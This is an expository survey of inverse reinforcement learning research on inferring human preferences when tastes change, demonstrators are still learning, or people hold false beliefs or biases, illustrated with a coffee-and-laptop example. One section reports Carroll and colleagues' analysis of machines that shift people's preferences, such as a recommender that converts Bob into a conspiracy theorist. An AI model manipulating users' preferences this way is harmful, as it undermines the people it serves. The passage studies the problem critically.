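- *Their taste changed.* The demonstrator did not mind coffee near the laptop before and minds it now. The laptop's weight in their reward went from 0 to −1.
- *They learned that it matters.* They always wanted the laptop to keep working, but only now found out that a few drops of coffee can ruin a keyboard. What they want is the same, and their beliefs about how to get it have changed. People can also learn about their own likes. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give the example of someone who doesn't know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they have tried it.
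- *They became skilled enough.* The weight was −1 from the start, but the demonstrator moves the cup by steering an unfamiliar robot arm. At first, turning was so awkward that it added a cost of 4 to the detour, which made the detour worse than the direct path by 2. By the third week that cost had gone, and the detour was better by 2.

All three explanations predict detours on 12% of trips before the change and 88% after it. From the third week on, the demonstrator also has the same weights and abilities under each, so the learner cannot tell from further trips across this table which explanation is right. It needs evidence from before the change, such as the following.

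| In the first two weeks | Taste changed | Learned that it matters | Became skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they steered around a hot pan | Smoothly | Smoothly | Clumsily |
| Whether they moved the laptop back from the table's edge | No | Yes | Yes |
| What they did when told that coffee ruins keyboards | Nothing new | Started taking detours | Nothing new |

The second row works because moving a laptop by hand takes no skill with the robot arm, and everyone knows that laptops break when they fall. Someone who moved it back already cared about it. In practice the causes may be mixed, since a person can also learn new things during three weeks of practice.

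How the learner should use the early trips depends on why the later ones differ. If the demonstrator's taste changed, the early trips are out of date. If the demonstrator lacked skill, the early trips give little evidence of how much they cared about the laptop, and a machine that steers well should have gone around it from the first day.

### Explaining change without a change of taste

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. When behaviour changes, they should look for the cause in prices, incomes and other circumstances. Anyone can explain a change afterwards by saying that tastes changed, but that explanation does not help to predict the next change.

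Stigler and Becker distinguished the goods people buy from the things they ultimately want, which they produce for themselves from goods, time and skill. Someone may listen to more music every year without having a growing taste for it. Each hour of listening adds to their knowledge of music, so they get more enjoyment from the next hour. Stigler and Becker gave similar accounts of addiction, habit, advertising and fashion.

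This is good advice for a learner at the coffee table, because the learner can check for new skills or new information. But if nobody can measure a person's stock of musical knowledge, saying that it grew explains no more than saying that their taste changed. In *Accounting for Tastes* (1996), Becker later included stocks of past experience and social influence in the utility function. The function stays fixed, but a person's preferences among ordinary goods can change as the stocks do, so the dispute is partly about whether to describe the same change as one in preferences or in stocks.

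Roboticists face the same choice of description. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) simulate people whose goals change, but note that one could equally describe the reward as fixed and only the subgoals as changing. They model the reward as changing because a robot will often have no representation of the larger goal. This is a practical reply to Stigler and Becker. The deeper, stable preference may exist, but a robot that cannot represent it still has to deal with the changes it observes.

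Data can refute the hypothesis that a person's tastes are fixed, provided the analyst decides beforehand what counts as the same good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents the standard test, which rests on a 1967 theorem by Sydney Afriat. Suppose that in the first week coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, and someone buys four coffees and one tea for 9. They could have bought one coffee and four teas for 6, so they evidently preferred the basket with more coffee. In the third week the prices are swapped, and they buy one coffee and four teas for 9, although the other basket would have cost only 6. No fixed taste fits both purchases if the person always prefers more to less.

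If they had bought mostly tea in the first week and mostly coffee in the third, a fixed taste could explain both choices, because each time the basket they passed up cost more than they spent. The general test looks for longer cycles of the same kind. A person can pass it even if their tastes changed, since a price change may hide a change of taste. If they fail, either something other than prices changed or they chose carelessly, but the test does not show which. No set of purchases can fail the test if the analyst is allowed to redefine coffee in the third week as a different product.

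### A reward that can change at every step

The opposite assumption, that the reward may change at any time, has no content at all unless something limits the changes. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a version of the formula that Cao and colleagues derived for a fixed reward. Every quantity except the dynamics now has a time step t, and λ is 1:

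rₜ(s,a) = log πₜ(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) vₜ₊₁(s′) + vₜ(s)

The values v can be chosen freely, except that they must be zero after the last step. Setting them all to zero leaves rₜ(s,a) = log πₜ(a|s), so the demonstrator's reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that they take it. This works for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, even if the demonstrator reverses course at every step.

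In a task with 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, the behaviour gives 20,000 log-probabilities. A reward that can change freely at each step also has 20,000 entries, so it can match them all. A fixed reward has 400 entries. Adding the 5,000 values gives 5,400 unknowns for 20,000 equations, so most behaviour fits no fixed reward, and finding one that fits is informative.

The same thing happens on a small scale at the coffee table if there are ten trips a week, with one detour in each of the first two weeks and nine in the third. The misfit listed in the table is the negative log-likelihood of the best-fitting weights. The penalised score adds half the logarithm of the number of trips for each fitted number. This score is half the Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule, and lower is better.

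| Model of the laptop weight | Misfit | Numbers fitted | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same on all 30 trips | 19.7 | 1 | 21.4 |
| One switch, after the second week | 9.8 | 3 | 14.9 |
| A new weight for every trip | 0 | 30 | 51.0 |

A model in which the weight changes once makes the recorded trips about 21,000 times as likely as a model with a constant weight does, but it requires two more parameters, a second weight and the date of the change. A learner that judged models by fit alone would instead choose a new weight for every trip, which fits the recorded trips perfectly but gives no information about the next one.

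### Smooth change

Methods for inferring changing rewards differ mainly in which changes they allow. In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), Ashwood, Jha and Pillow assume gradual change. Their method, *dynamic IRL*, models the reward as a weighted sum of a few fixed maps, each of which scores the places in an environment for one goal. The weights drift in small random steps. According to *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), they developed the method because fatigue, satiation and curiosity can change what an animal wants.

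Dynamic IRL estimates a curve over time for each weight, and the analyst reads off when one goal overtook another. It has no separate step for detecting a switch. If the demonstrator's laptop weight fell overnight from 0 to −1, its assumption that weights change in small steps would tend to spread the estimated fall over several days. The method is also slow because it solves a separate planning problem for every time step.

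### A few goals with switches between them

A second group of methods assumes that the demonstrator switches between a small number of fixed rewards, often called intentions. Multi-intention inverse Q-learning treats the switches as a Markov chain, so the chance of switching depends only on the present intention. This cannot represent a person who gives up after the fifth failure but not after the first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, which accounts for history by adding recent states to the description of the present one. But with 127 states, tracking even two at a time means 16,129 combinations.

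Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM), instead use a small recurrent neural network, which compresses everything that has happened so far in a trajectory into a short list of numbers. From these it computes a probability for each intention at each step. Fitting the model means repeating three steps:

1. For every action, multiply the network's probability for each intention by how likely the action is under that intention's reward. Rescale the results to sum to 1.
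2. Train the network to predict these shares.
3. Re-estimate each reward from all the actions, counting each action in proportion to its share.

If the network gives "protect the laptop" a probability of 30% and "hurry" 70%, and the demonstrator then takes the detour, the probability of "protect the laptop" rises to 76%, because the detour is 88% likely under that intention and only 12% likely under "hurry". A switch appears as a step at which a different intention becomes the most probable.

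Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated walker whose probability of giving up on its goal rises by 15 percentage points, up to 90%, each time it meets a barrier. PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best, and its estimates followed the hidden count of barriers. In their figures, PRISM also recovered the values of states most accurately for the intention of giving up. For the intention of pursuing the goal, a method that assumes a single reward had a smaller error (2.06 against 2.40), although they report that PRISM was the most accurate for both.

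They then used recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. A mouse could drink at one end point, but no more than once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM found one that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance and one for exploring. These were much like the intentions that dynamic IRL and SWIRL had found in the same data. PRISM's average log-likelihood on new data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL.

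The third test used recordings of people steering a robot arm. With four intentions, the model divided the movements into approaching or leaving an object, gripping it, carrying it and idling. Sheng and colleagues tried up to six intentions, and the fit kept improving, but they chose four because the extra ones captured brief gripper adjustments with no obvious meaning.

These results show that the model can divide a recording into sensible phases, but not that the phases are changes in what someone cares about. A person who grips a cup and then carries it wanted the cup on the other side of the table the whole time, and a mouse that leaves the water after drinking may have the same tastes as before. Stigler and Becker would say that its circumstances changed. The switches in these experiments also happen within a single trajectory, so to find a change in the third week, the learner would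 have to treat three weeks of trips as one long sequence.

### The fewest switches

Shehab and colleagues don't assume that intentions change gradually or that their number is known. They look for the sequence of rewards that explains the behaviour with the fewest switches. They work backwards from the end because the value of an action depends on the rewards that come after it. The procedure finds the longest final stretch that one fixed reward can explain, places a switch just before it, and repeats the search on the earlier steps. It finds where each stretch begins by testing the midpoint of the remaining steps and then repeatedly halving the range. They prove that no sequence explains the behaviour with fewer switches, and that the computation stays manageable as the problem grows.

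They tested the procedure on a 5 × 5 grid where the reward switched five times in 50 steps. It found all five switches when given the exact probability of every action at every step. It needed an enormous number of recorded trajectories when it had to estimate those probabilities from them.

| Trajectories | Average number of switches found (true number 5) |
|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
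| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

With less data, the procedure allows for larger errors in its estimates, so a history with fewer switches can fit. It never found more switches than there were. Erring in this direction is sensible, but it means that finding no switch is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. The method also requires all the trajectories to switch at the same moments. The coffee drinker goes through the third week only once, so the method would have to use a short list of features instead of a separate reward for every state and action.

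In a second method, Shehab and colleagues let the reward change at every step but require that it always be expressed with the same few features, which the learner must also find. They tested whether the result carried over to two new grids, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. The scores are log-likelihoods of what a demonstrator with the true reward would do in those grids, and higher (closer to zero) is better.

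| Basis for the prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Changing reward, few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Single fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old behaviour, copied unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

A single inferred reward did worse than copying in both grids, which removes the usual advantage of inferring one. Dynamic IRL did worse than copying in one grid, even though the true weights had drifted in the way it assumes. This may be because it had far less data, since it was too slow for the researchers to give it as many demonstrations.

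None of these models distinguishes between the three explanations from the third week. Each treats every lasting change in behaviour as a change in the reward, so a demonstrator who has only learned to steer will appear to have new preferences.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Giles and Chan keep the reward fixed and let the demonstrator learn. The demonstrator estimates how good each action is, acts on those estimates in a noisily rational way, and updates them after each trajectory according to some rule. The machine also assumes an update rule. For each candidate reward, it computes what the demonstrator would have learned from the trajectories so far and how likely their next trajectory would then be, and raises or lowers the candidate's probability accordingly.

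A demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more than an experienced one. In Giles and Chan's example, one action usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. Suppose the fruit the demonstrator likes is worth 2 and the other −2, with β = 1. An experienced demonstrator knows the odds. If ε is 0, two of their choices provide 0.96 of a possible 1 bit of information about which fruit they like. At ε = 0.4, the choice hardly affects the result, so the demonstrator chooses almost at random and two choices provide 0.20 bits. At ε = 0.5, they provide none.

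A learning demonstrator who knows nothing at first picks at random, so their first choice is uninformative. If it produces an apple, they repeat the choice 88% of the time if they like apples and 12% of the time if they dislike them. The second choice provides 0.47 bits, whatever ε is, because the machine observes which fruit the demonstrator is reacting to.

This also helps distinguish rewards that lead to the same experienced behaviour. Giles and Chan built four rewards that differ only by potential shaping, so an experienced demonstrator behaves identically under all of them. After 500 trajectories from such a demonstrator, the true reward still had its initial probability of one in four. With a learning demonstrator and β = 5, its probability rose to nearly 1, because the demonstrator behaves differently under each reward while it is still learning.

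In a 5 × 5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, a learning demonstrator could be more informative than an experienced one when choices were noisy (β = 2), but the experienced one was more informative when choices were careful (β = 10). Mistaking one kind of demonstrator for the other left the probability of the true reward barely above its initial 4% after 181 trajectories. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did much less harm. In one case, the probability of the true reward still reached at least 20% over most of the range of rules tried.

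Researchers often let people practise before they start recording. This makes sense if the learner assumes experienced demonstrators, but it loses trips that could have been the most informative. Giles and Chan's demonstrators were all simulated, with learning rules taken from reinforcement learning, so it is still unclear how well such rules describe people. Instead of choosing a rule, Tian and colleagues use recordings of people learning a task to train a neural network that predicts how their estimates change from moment to moment. However, the network applies only to that task.

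### What a machine can count on

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a machine can infer by assuming only that the demonstrator gets better over time. They compare two precise definitions of getting better.

A *no-regret* demonstrator may learn in any way, as long as their average regret per step goes to zero. Regret is the total reward they would have earned by always taking the best action, minus the reward they did earn. After T steps, it is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. For example, if f(T) = √T, the average regret is at most 0.1 per step after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

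The second kind of demonstrator *converges to noisily rational choice*. They choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β R̂ₜ(a)), where R̂ₜ is their current estimate of the reward. The estimate must approach the true reward fast enough that its total error also grows more slowly than T. This demonstrator never stops making occasional mistakes.

| What the machine tries to recover | No-regret demonstrator | Converges to noisily rational choice |
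|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| The probabilities of all actions under noisily rational choice | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Possible |

"Possible" means the machine's average error goes to zero. The table is the same when there are several states, except that the last row is about action values, which include the rewards expected later.

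For the no-regret demonstrator, the machine only has to treat their latest action as the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total shortfall is then at most 1 more than theirs. It cannot learn more than this in general, because a demonstrator who takes the detour on every trip from the first day has no regret whether the detour is far better than the direct path or equally good.

With the other kind of demonstrator, the machine calculates how often they have taken each action, as a share of the total, then divides the logarithm of each share by β. This gives the rewards up to an added constant. The machine must know β and have seen every action at least once, and the guarantee gets weaker if some actions are very rare.

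The machine's estimate can also converge slowly because the early trips stay in the count. If a person takes detours 12% of the time over the first 20 trips and 88% of the time after that, the detour's true advantage is 2, but it takes about 220 of the later trips for the machine's estimate to reach 1.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that people may not learn this way, since the model requires them to end up with perfect estimates of the reward.

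These impossibility results do not contradict Giles and Chan. Their machine had a rough model of how the demonstrator learned, so it could interpret each change. The impossibility results concern guarantees that must hold for every no-regret demonstrator, including one who never changes. A household robot probably falls somewhere between these two cases.

### Which preference should count

If the demonstrator became more skilled, the early and late trips reflect the same preference. If they learned that coffee ruins keyboards, the later trips reflect that preference more accurately. A real change of taste is harder to interpret because the earlier preference was not a mistake.

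*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. She could use the same words for different reasons. If her doctor has meanwhile withdrawn the diagnosis, the second request is better informed. If she is just hungry, it is exactly the request she wanted the assistant to refuse.

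Carroll and colleagues' formal model includes the person's cognitive state (their preferences, beliefs and emotions) in its description of the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change the person's cognitive state. If no single way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which reward function counts.

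In another of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the machine showed them to him, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. One natural rule scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment. The first exposure then scores −100 and every later one +100, so over more than two rounds the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks follow much the same rule, because people click on what they want at the time.

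The other obvious rule is to score everything by what the person wanted at the start. This protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, then under this rule the machine should keep him one, even though he could come to see things differently. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences could encourage thought patterns that the client would otherwise have come to question.

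Stigler and Becker's approach still requires the choice. A single fixed reward can depend on Bob's cognitive state, but someone must decide how to score showing him conspiracies in each state, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this is the original question. They compared eight rules, and each either rewarded some influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that in many situations the machine could do nothing. They also found that retelling an example with the same numbers but a different story can make the influence seem welcome, so a reward function alone may not be enough to tell whether influence is acceptable.

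Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, after which he would dislike the life. Neither his earlier nor his later preference seems clearly the right one to follow. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to resolve such conflicts.

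### Changes that the learner causes

Machines that act among people can cause the changes in people's behavior that they later observe. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulations, a person steers a robot arm towards a cup in a straight line. The robot has information that grasps made this way often fail and that approaching from above works better. The arm's movement is an equal mix of the person's command and the robot's. The robot is rewarded for doing the task well while staying close to the person's commands, but not for changing the person's mind.

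Even so, a robot that could predict how the person learns pushed harder at the beginning. The person came to prefer the approach from above, and the robot then had less to do. A robot that assumed the person's preference was fixed kept working against them and eventually gave in. The influence helped because the researchers gave the robot the correct reward. With a wrong reward, the same planning would have moved the person towards a worse approach.

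Some evidence comes from real people, but only about skill. Ten participants steered a robot arm that consistently drifted to one side. When the robot exaggerated the drift early on, they learned faster how to compensate, and their commands were significantly closer to the best ones than when they learned alone (p = 0.001). The experiment did not test whether a robot can change what people want.

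The machine at the coffee table might wrongly conclude in the first week that the demonstrator avoids laptops, and carry every cup around the laptop from then on. If the demonstrator has picked up the habit from watching it by the third week, the machine will count each of their detours as confirmation, even though its own behaviour caused them. Any demonstrations recorded before the machine started work would reveal the problem. A few demonstrations in a room where the machine has never carried anything might also reveal it, because the demonstrator may not have extended the habit to that room.

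## Mistakes and false beliefs

A demonstrator carrying coffee across a table goes around a closed cardboard box because they think there is a laptop inside. The box is empty, which the learner can tell from its recording of someone unpacking it. If the learner assumes the demonstrator also knows this, it will infer that they dislike boxes. It will then carry coffee around every box but won't avoid a laptop in plain view.

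Behaviour depends on what a person wants, what they believe and how they choose, but the learner observes only the behaviour. As before, the detour adds 2 steps and avoids 4 steps near the object. Let b be the probability the demonstrator gives to a laptop being in the box, and p_L their penalty for each step near a laptop. The detour's advantage for them is then 4·b·p_L − 2. If they are certain the box contains a laptop and their penalty is 1, the advantage is 2 and they take the detour 88% of the time. Someone who gives the laptop a probability of 0.5 and has a penalty of 2 behaves the same way. The table shows how often three demonstrators would take the detour in three scenes.

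| Demonstrator | Closed box | Open, empty box | Laptop in plain view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes boxes (penalty 1) | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| Dislikes laptops (penalty 1), certain that one is inside | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Dislikes laptops more (penalty 2), thinks one is inside with probability 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 99.8% |

Opening the box and bringing out a laptop distinguishes the three, but only because the learner assumes that people believe what they see and that their choices are noisily rational.

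### Any reward can fit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how little a learner can infer from behaviour without assumptions of this kind. Their "planner" is whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including the person's skill, biases and errors. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy π, so p(R) = π. The learner has to split the policy into a planner and a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already knows the policy perfectly in every state, so more data would not help.

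For every reward, some planner turns it into the observed policy. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose the planner that returns this policy whatever the reward is. The table lists five ways to split a policy into a planner and a reward, using a demonstrator who goes straight across a clear table but around a laptop.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fairly competent, with some human biases | Penalises length and steps near the laptop |
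| The same, but pursues the opposite of its reward | Favours length and steps near the laptop |
| Indifferent: behaves this way whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the demonstrator does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the demonstrator does, 0 for anything else |

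The greedy planner in the fourth row is also fully rational, since no behavior could earn more under that reward than the demonstrator's own. The person therefore never makes a mistake on this reading, whereas everything they do is wrong on the anti-greedy reading.

These differences can cause harm. A machine that adopted the second row, with weights of +1 on length and on the laptop, would score the direct path at 14 and the detour at 12, so it would carry the coffee past the laptop. Nor could it protect itself by compromising between possible rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that whatever a machine does, some possible reward makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. For example, if there are two routes and two opposite rewards, each favoring a different route, a machine that tosses a coin loses half as much on average as one that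 always takes the wrong route. Any other mixture of the routes loses more than that under one of the rewards.

### Does simplicity pick out the right explanation?

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy and takes only a few more lines of code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are almost as simple as the policy, because a short addition to the policy's program produces each of them.

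Suppose the shortest program for the policy has 10,000 bits, each of these false pairs needs 100 more, and the true pair needs 12,000 in total. Under a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit, each false pair is 2^1,900 times as probable as the true one.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the true pair is longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. They point out that human biases are intricate, and a true account of the planner has to include their details. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But biases also shape the policy, so a program for the policy has to reproduce their effects too. If the real planner and reward were the shortest description of a person's behaviour, the three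 false pairs would be longer by the bits needed to build them from that description, and a preference for simplicity would favour the true pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that choosing a split requires information that is not in the policy. People disagree, both between and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational, and the same person may judge differently when the question is reworded. This makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it.

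The reversed pair in the second row does not depend on the conjecture. It differs from the true pair by two changes of sign, so the two are about equally complex. A small difference in complexity could still matter, since ten extra bits would make a pair about 1,000 times less probable. But a program that minimises is not necessarily longer than one that maximises, so the false pair may not be the one with the extra bits.

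Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the true pair would be the simplest in a language that had a single symbol for it, but designing that language would require already knowing the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting running time, which leaves essentially the same problem. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, fails because each of the three false pairs has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be equally complex excludes those three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest.

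### Why watching more behaviour is not enough

Comparing scenes can separate rewards that look alike in a single scene, but it can't separate the pairs in this argument, because the policy they are built from already covers every scene. The clear table, the laptop, and the box both open and closed can all be states in one large model, and each row of the earlier table then reproduces every change of route. For example, the reversed pair predicts a detour when the laptop appears just as well as the true pair does. A new scene can eliminate a pair only if the pair's prediction there differs from what the person does, which never happens with a pair constructed from the complete policy.

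Cao, Rolland and their colleagues proved that two situations can determine a reward up to a constant. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which leaves the planner open, because the proofs assume a noisily rational demonstrator with a known β. That assumption fixes the planner, and a second situation then narrows down the rewards that fit it.

### Assumptions and other evidence

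Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are plausible or which ways of choosing are reasonable. They say these assumptions cannot be deduced from observation, and compare this to David Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be cannot be deduced from statements about what is.

Fairly weak assumptions can exclude many explanations of a person's behaviour. If the learner assumes that people come reasonably close to getting what they want, it can reject the reversed pair. Kim and colleagues' method makes such an assumption by setting a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. With a limit of 1, the reversed weights fail because they give the detour a score of 12, which is 2 below the direct path's 14. A reward of zero still passes, but the learner can exclude it by assuming that behaviour responds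 to the reward. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of a few features, with the same weights in every scene, also leaves little room for a reward that is highest for whatever the person does. The noisily rational model with a fixed list of features makes all of these assumptions.

People can judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Agreement does not make those assumptions correct, and people do not always agree. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

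Another possibility is to examine how a person reaches a decision. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She holds a full house that only one possible hand can beat, and she calls rather than folds. She may want money and calculate from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether her reasoning started from the cards or from Bob's manner. To do this, the observer would need to know which parts of the process represent the cards and which represent winning, and nobody has labelled those parts in a human brain.

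Asking the demonstrator about the box is easier, but their answer is also behaviour. "I thought there was a laptop in it" is very good evidence if the learner assumes that people usually report their thoughts honestly. But someone who loves carrying coffee past laptops would say the same thing if their planner reversed everything.

Psychologists have also described many systematic errors, and a learner can assume the planner makes only those, but this still depends on a normative assumption about what counts as an error. Researchers count the effect of social security numbers on how people value wine as an error because almost everyone agrees that the digits are irrelevant to the wine's value. The Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choices between gambles, is less clear. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) studied it, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed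 their minds after hearing an argument.

So the theorem rules out inference without assumptions, which leaves open how accurate the assumptions have to be.

### Harmless and harmful errors in the model

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which wrong assumptions about how a person chooses still let a learner infer an acceptable reward. Their learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that explains the behaviour under the model it assumes, while the person actually chooses in some other way. The inferred reward is acceptable if it has the same best policies as the true one or, under a stricter criterion, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

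| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness, and others that are hard to describe | A wrong weight on randomness |
| Always optimal | None | None, and even a correct model gives no guarantee |

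Maximum causal entropy is the 2010 version of maximum-entropy IRL. The noisily rational model is the most tolerant of the three. A learner can use it even when a person's errors follow a quite different pattern from the one it assumes, as long as the person makes the best choice more often than any other.

A wrong β is harmless only if the learner has not fixed the scale of the reward in some other way. Suppose the demonstrator's β is 0.42 and the learner assumes 1. The demonstrator takes the better route 70% of the time, both on the clear table and with the laptop. A learner that estimates both weights gets −0.42 for each. These weights are too small in magnitude but in the right proportion, so a machine that uses them chooses correctly. A learner that instead holds the length weight at −1, as in many of the earlier examples, gets −0.71 for the laptop from the demonstrations with the laptop.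 On a table where the detour is 3 steps longer than the direct path, its machine takes the direct path, although the detour is better by 1 under the demonstrator's reward.

Errors about the discount factor γ or about what each action leads to are more serious. Skalse and Abate proved that, for almost any natural model of choice, such an error removes the guarantee that the best policies under the inferred reward are also best under the true one. Suppose that at the end of a trip the demonstrator can put the cup on the bare table, which is worth 5 to them, or carry it for two more steps to a coaster, which is worth 8. With γ = 0.7, the coaster is worth 8 × 0.49 = 3.9 at the moment of choice, so they use the table. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 and optimal choice infers that the coaster is worth at most 5/0.81, or about 6.2. A machine that plans with γ = 0.9 would use the coaster under the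 true reward, but under the inferred reward the coaster is no better than the table.

Skalse and Abate found this surprising, since researchers tend to choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. The closed box is an example of the other error. The demonstrator plans for a table on which the direct path leads past a laptop, but the learner assumes that they planned for the real table.

These results are about exact agreement, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct γ to give nearly correct best policies. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that a very mild error in the behavioural model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. This result doesn't establish how often such errors occur, so it is a reason to test a behavioural model before relying on it, but not proof that inferred rewards are usually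 wrong.

### How biased behaviour misleads a learner

Testing a model of choice on real people is difficult because nobody has an independent record of their true rewards. Researchers could ask people what their rewards are, but they would have to assume that the answers were unbiased. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people whose rewards and biases they knew.

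Researchers simulated irrational people by starting with the calculation a rational planner uses to value a state, which combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes next, and changing one part at a time. This gave eight kinds of irrationality, each with an adjustable strength. Some simulated people chose noisily, and some expected good outcomes more often than they occur. Others overestimated their control over events, felt losses more strongly than gains, cared only about the best moment of an experience, or were short-sighted in one of three ways.

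The main test used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. In each environment, three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gives 64 candidate rewards. The learner saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly. The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the true reward, so lower is better.

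A learner that treated every simulated person as noisily rational did far worse than one with the correct model of each bias. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior beliefs. One of the paper's examples, a grid with two rewards, shows how watching a person can make the learner's estimate worse. A person who plans at most four steps ahead notices only the nearer reward and walks to it, even if the other is much larger. A noisily rational person would take that path only if the nearer reward was not much smaller. So when the farther reward is much larger, the learner rules that possibility out, and each further trip makes it more confident in its mistake.

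An imperfect model of the person's biases was still useful. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better in many cases than one that assumed noisy rationality. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also caused less error than ignoring short-sightedness.

### Inferring biases together with preferences

If a learner only needs to assume the right kind of bias, it can consider several kinds and infer the bias and the person's preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann report that *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this with Bayesian inference, for biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. Evans and colleagues also showed that assuming noisy rationality can fail, because a mistake that someone keeps repeating looks like a preference.

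Hyperbolic discounting leads people to abandon their plans. In a common version, a person divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose k is 1, turning off for the detour takes an effort of 2, and protecting the laptop is worth 4 three steps after the turn. Six steps before the turn, the effort counts as 2/7 = 0.29 and the laptop as 4/10 = 0.40, so the demonstrator sets off towards the detour. At the turn, the effort counts as 2 and the laptop as 4/4 = 1, so they go straight on. Someone with a constant discount factor would never change their mind this way, because moving closer multiplies both values by the same factor.

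A learner that uses only the completed trips will infer that the person doesn't care, because the cup goes past the laptop every time. If its hypotheses include hyperbolic discounting, it can treat the repeated change of direction as evidence that the person does care but loses their resolve. It must also assume that the change of mind is the mistake, since the same trips would fit someone whose early plans were mistaken.

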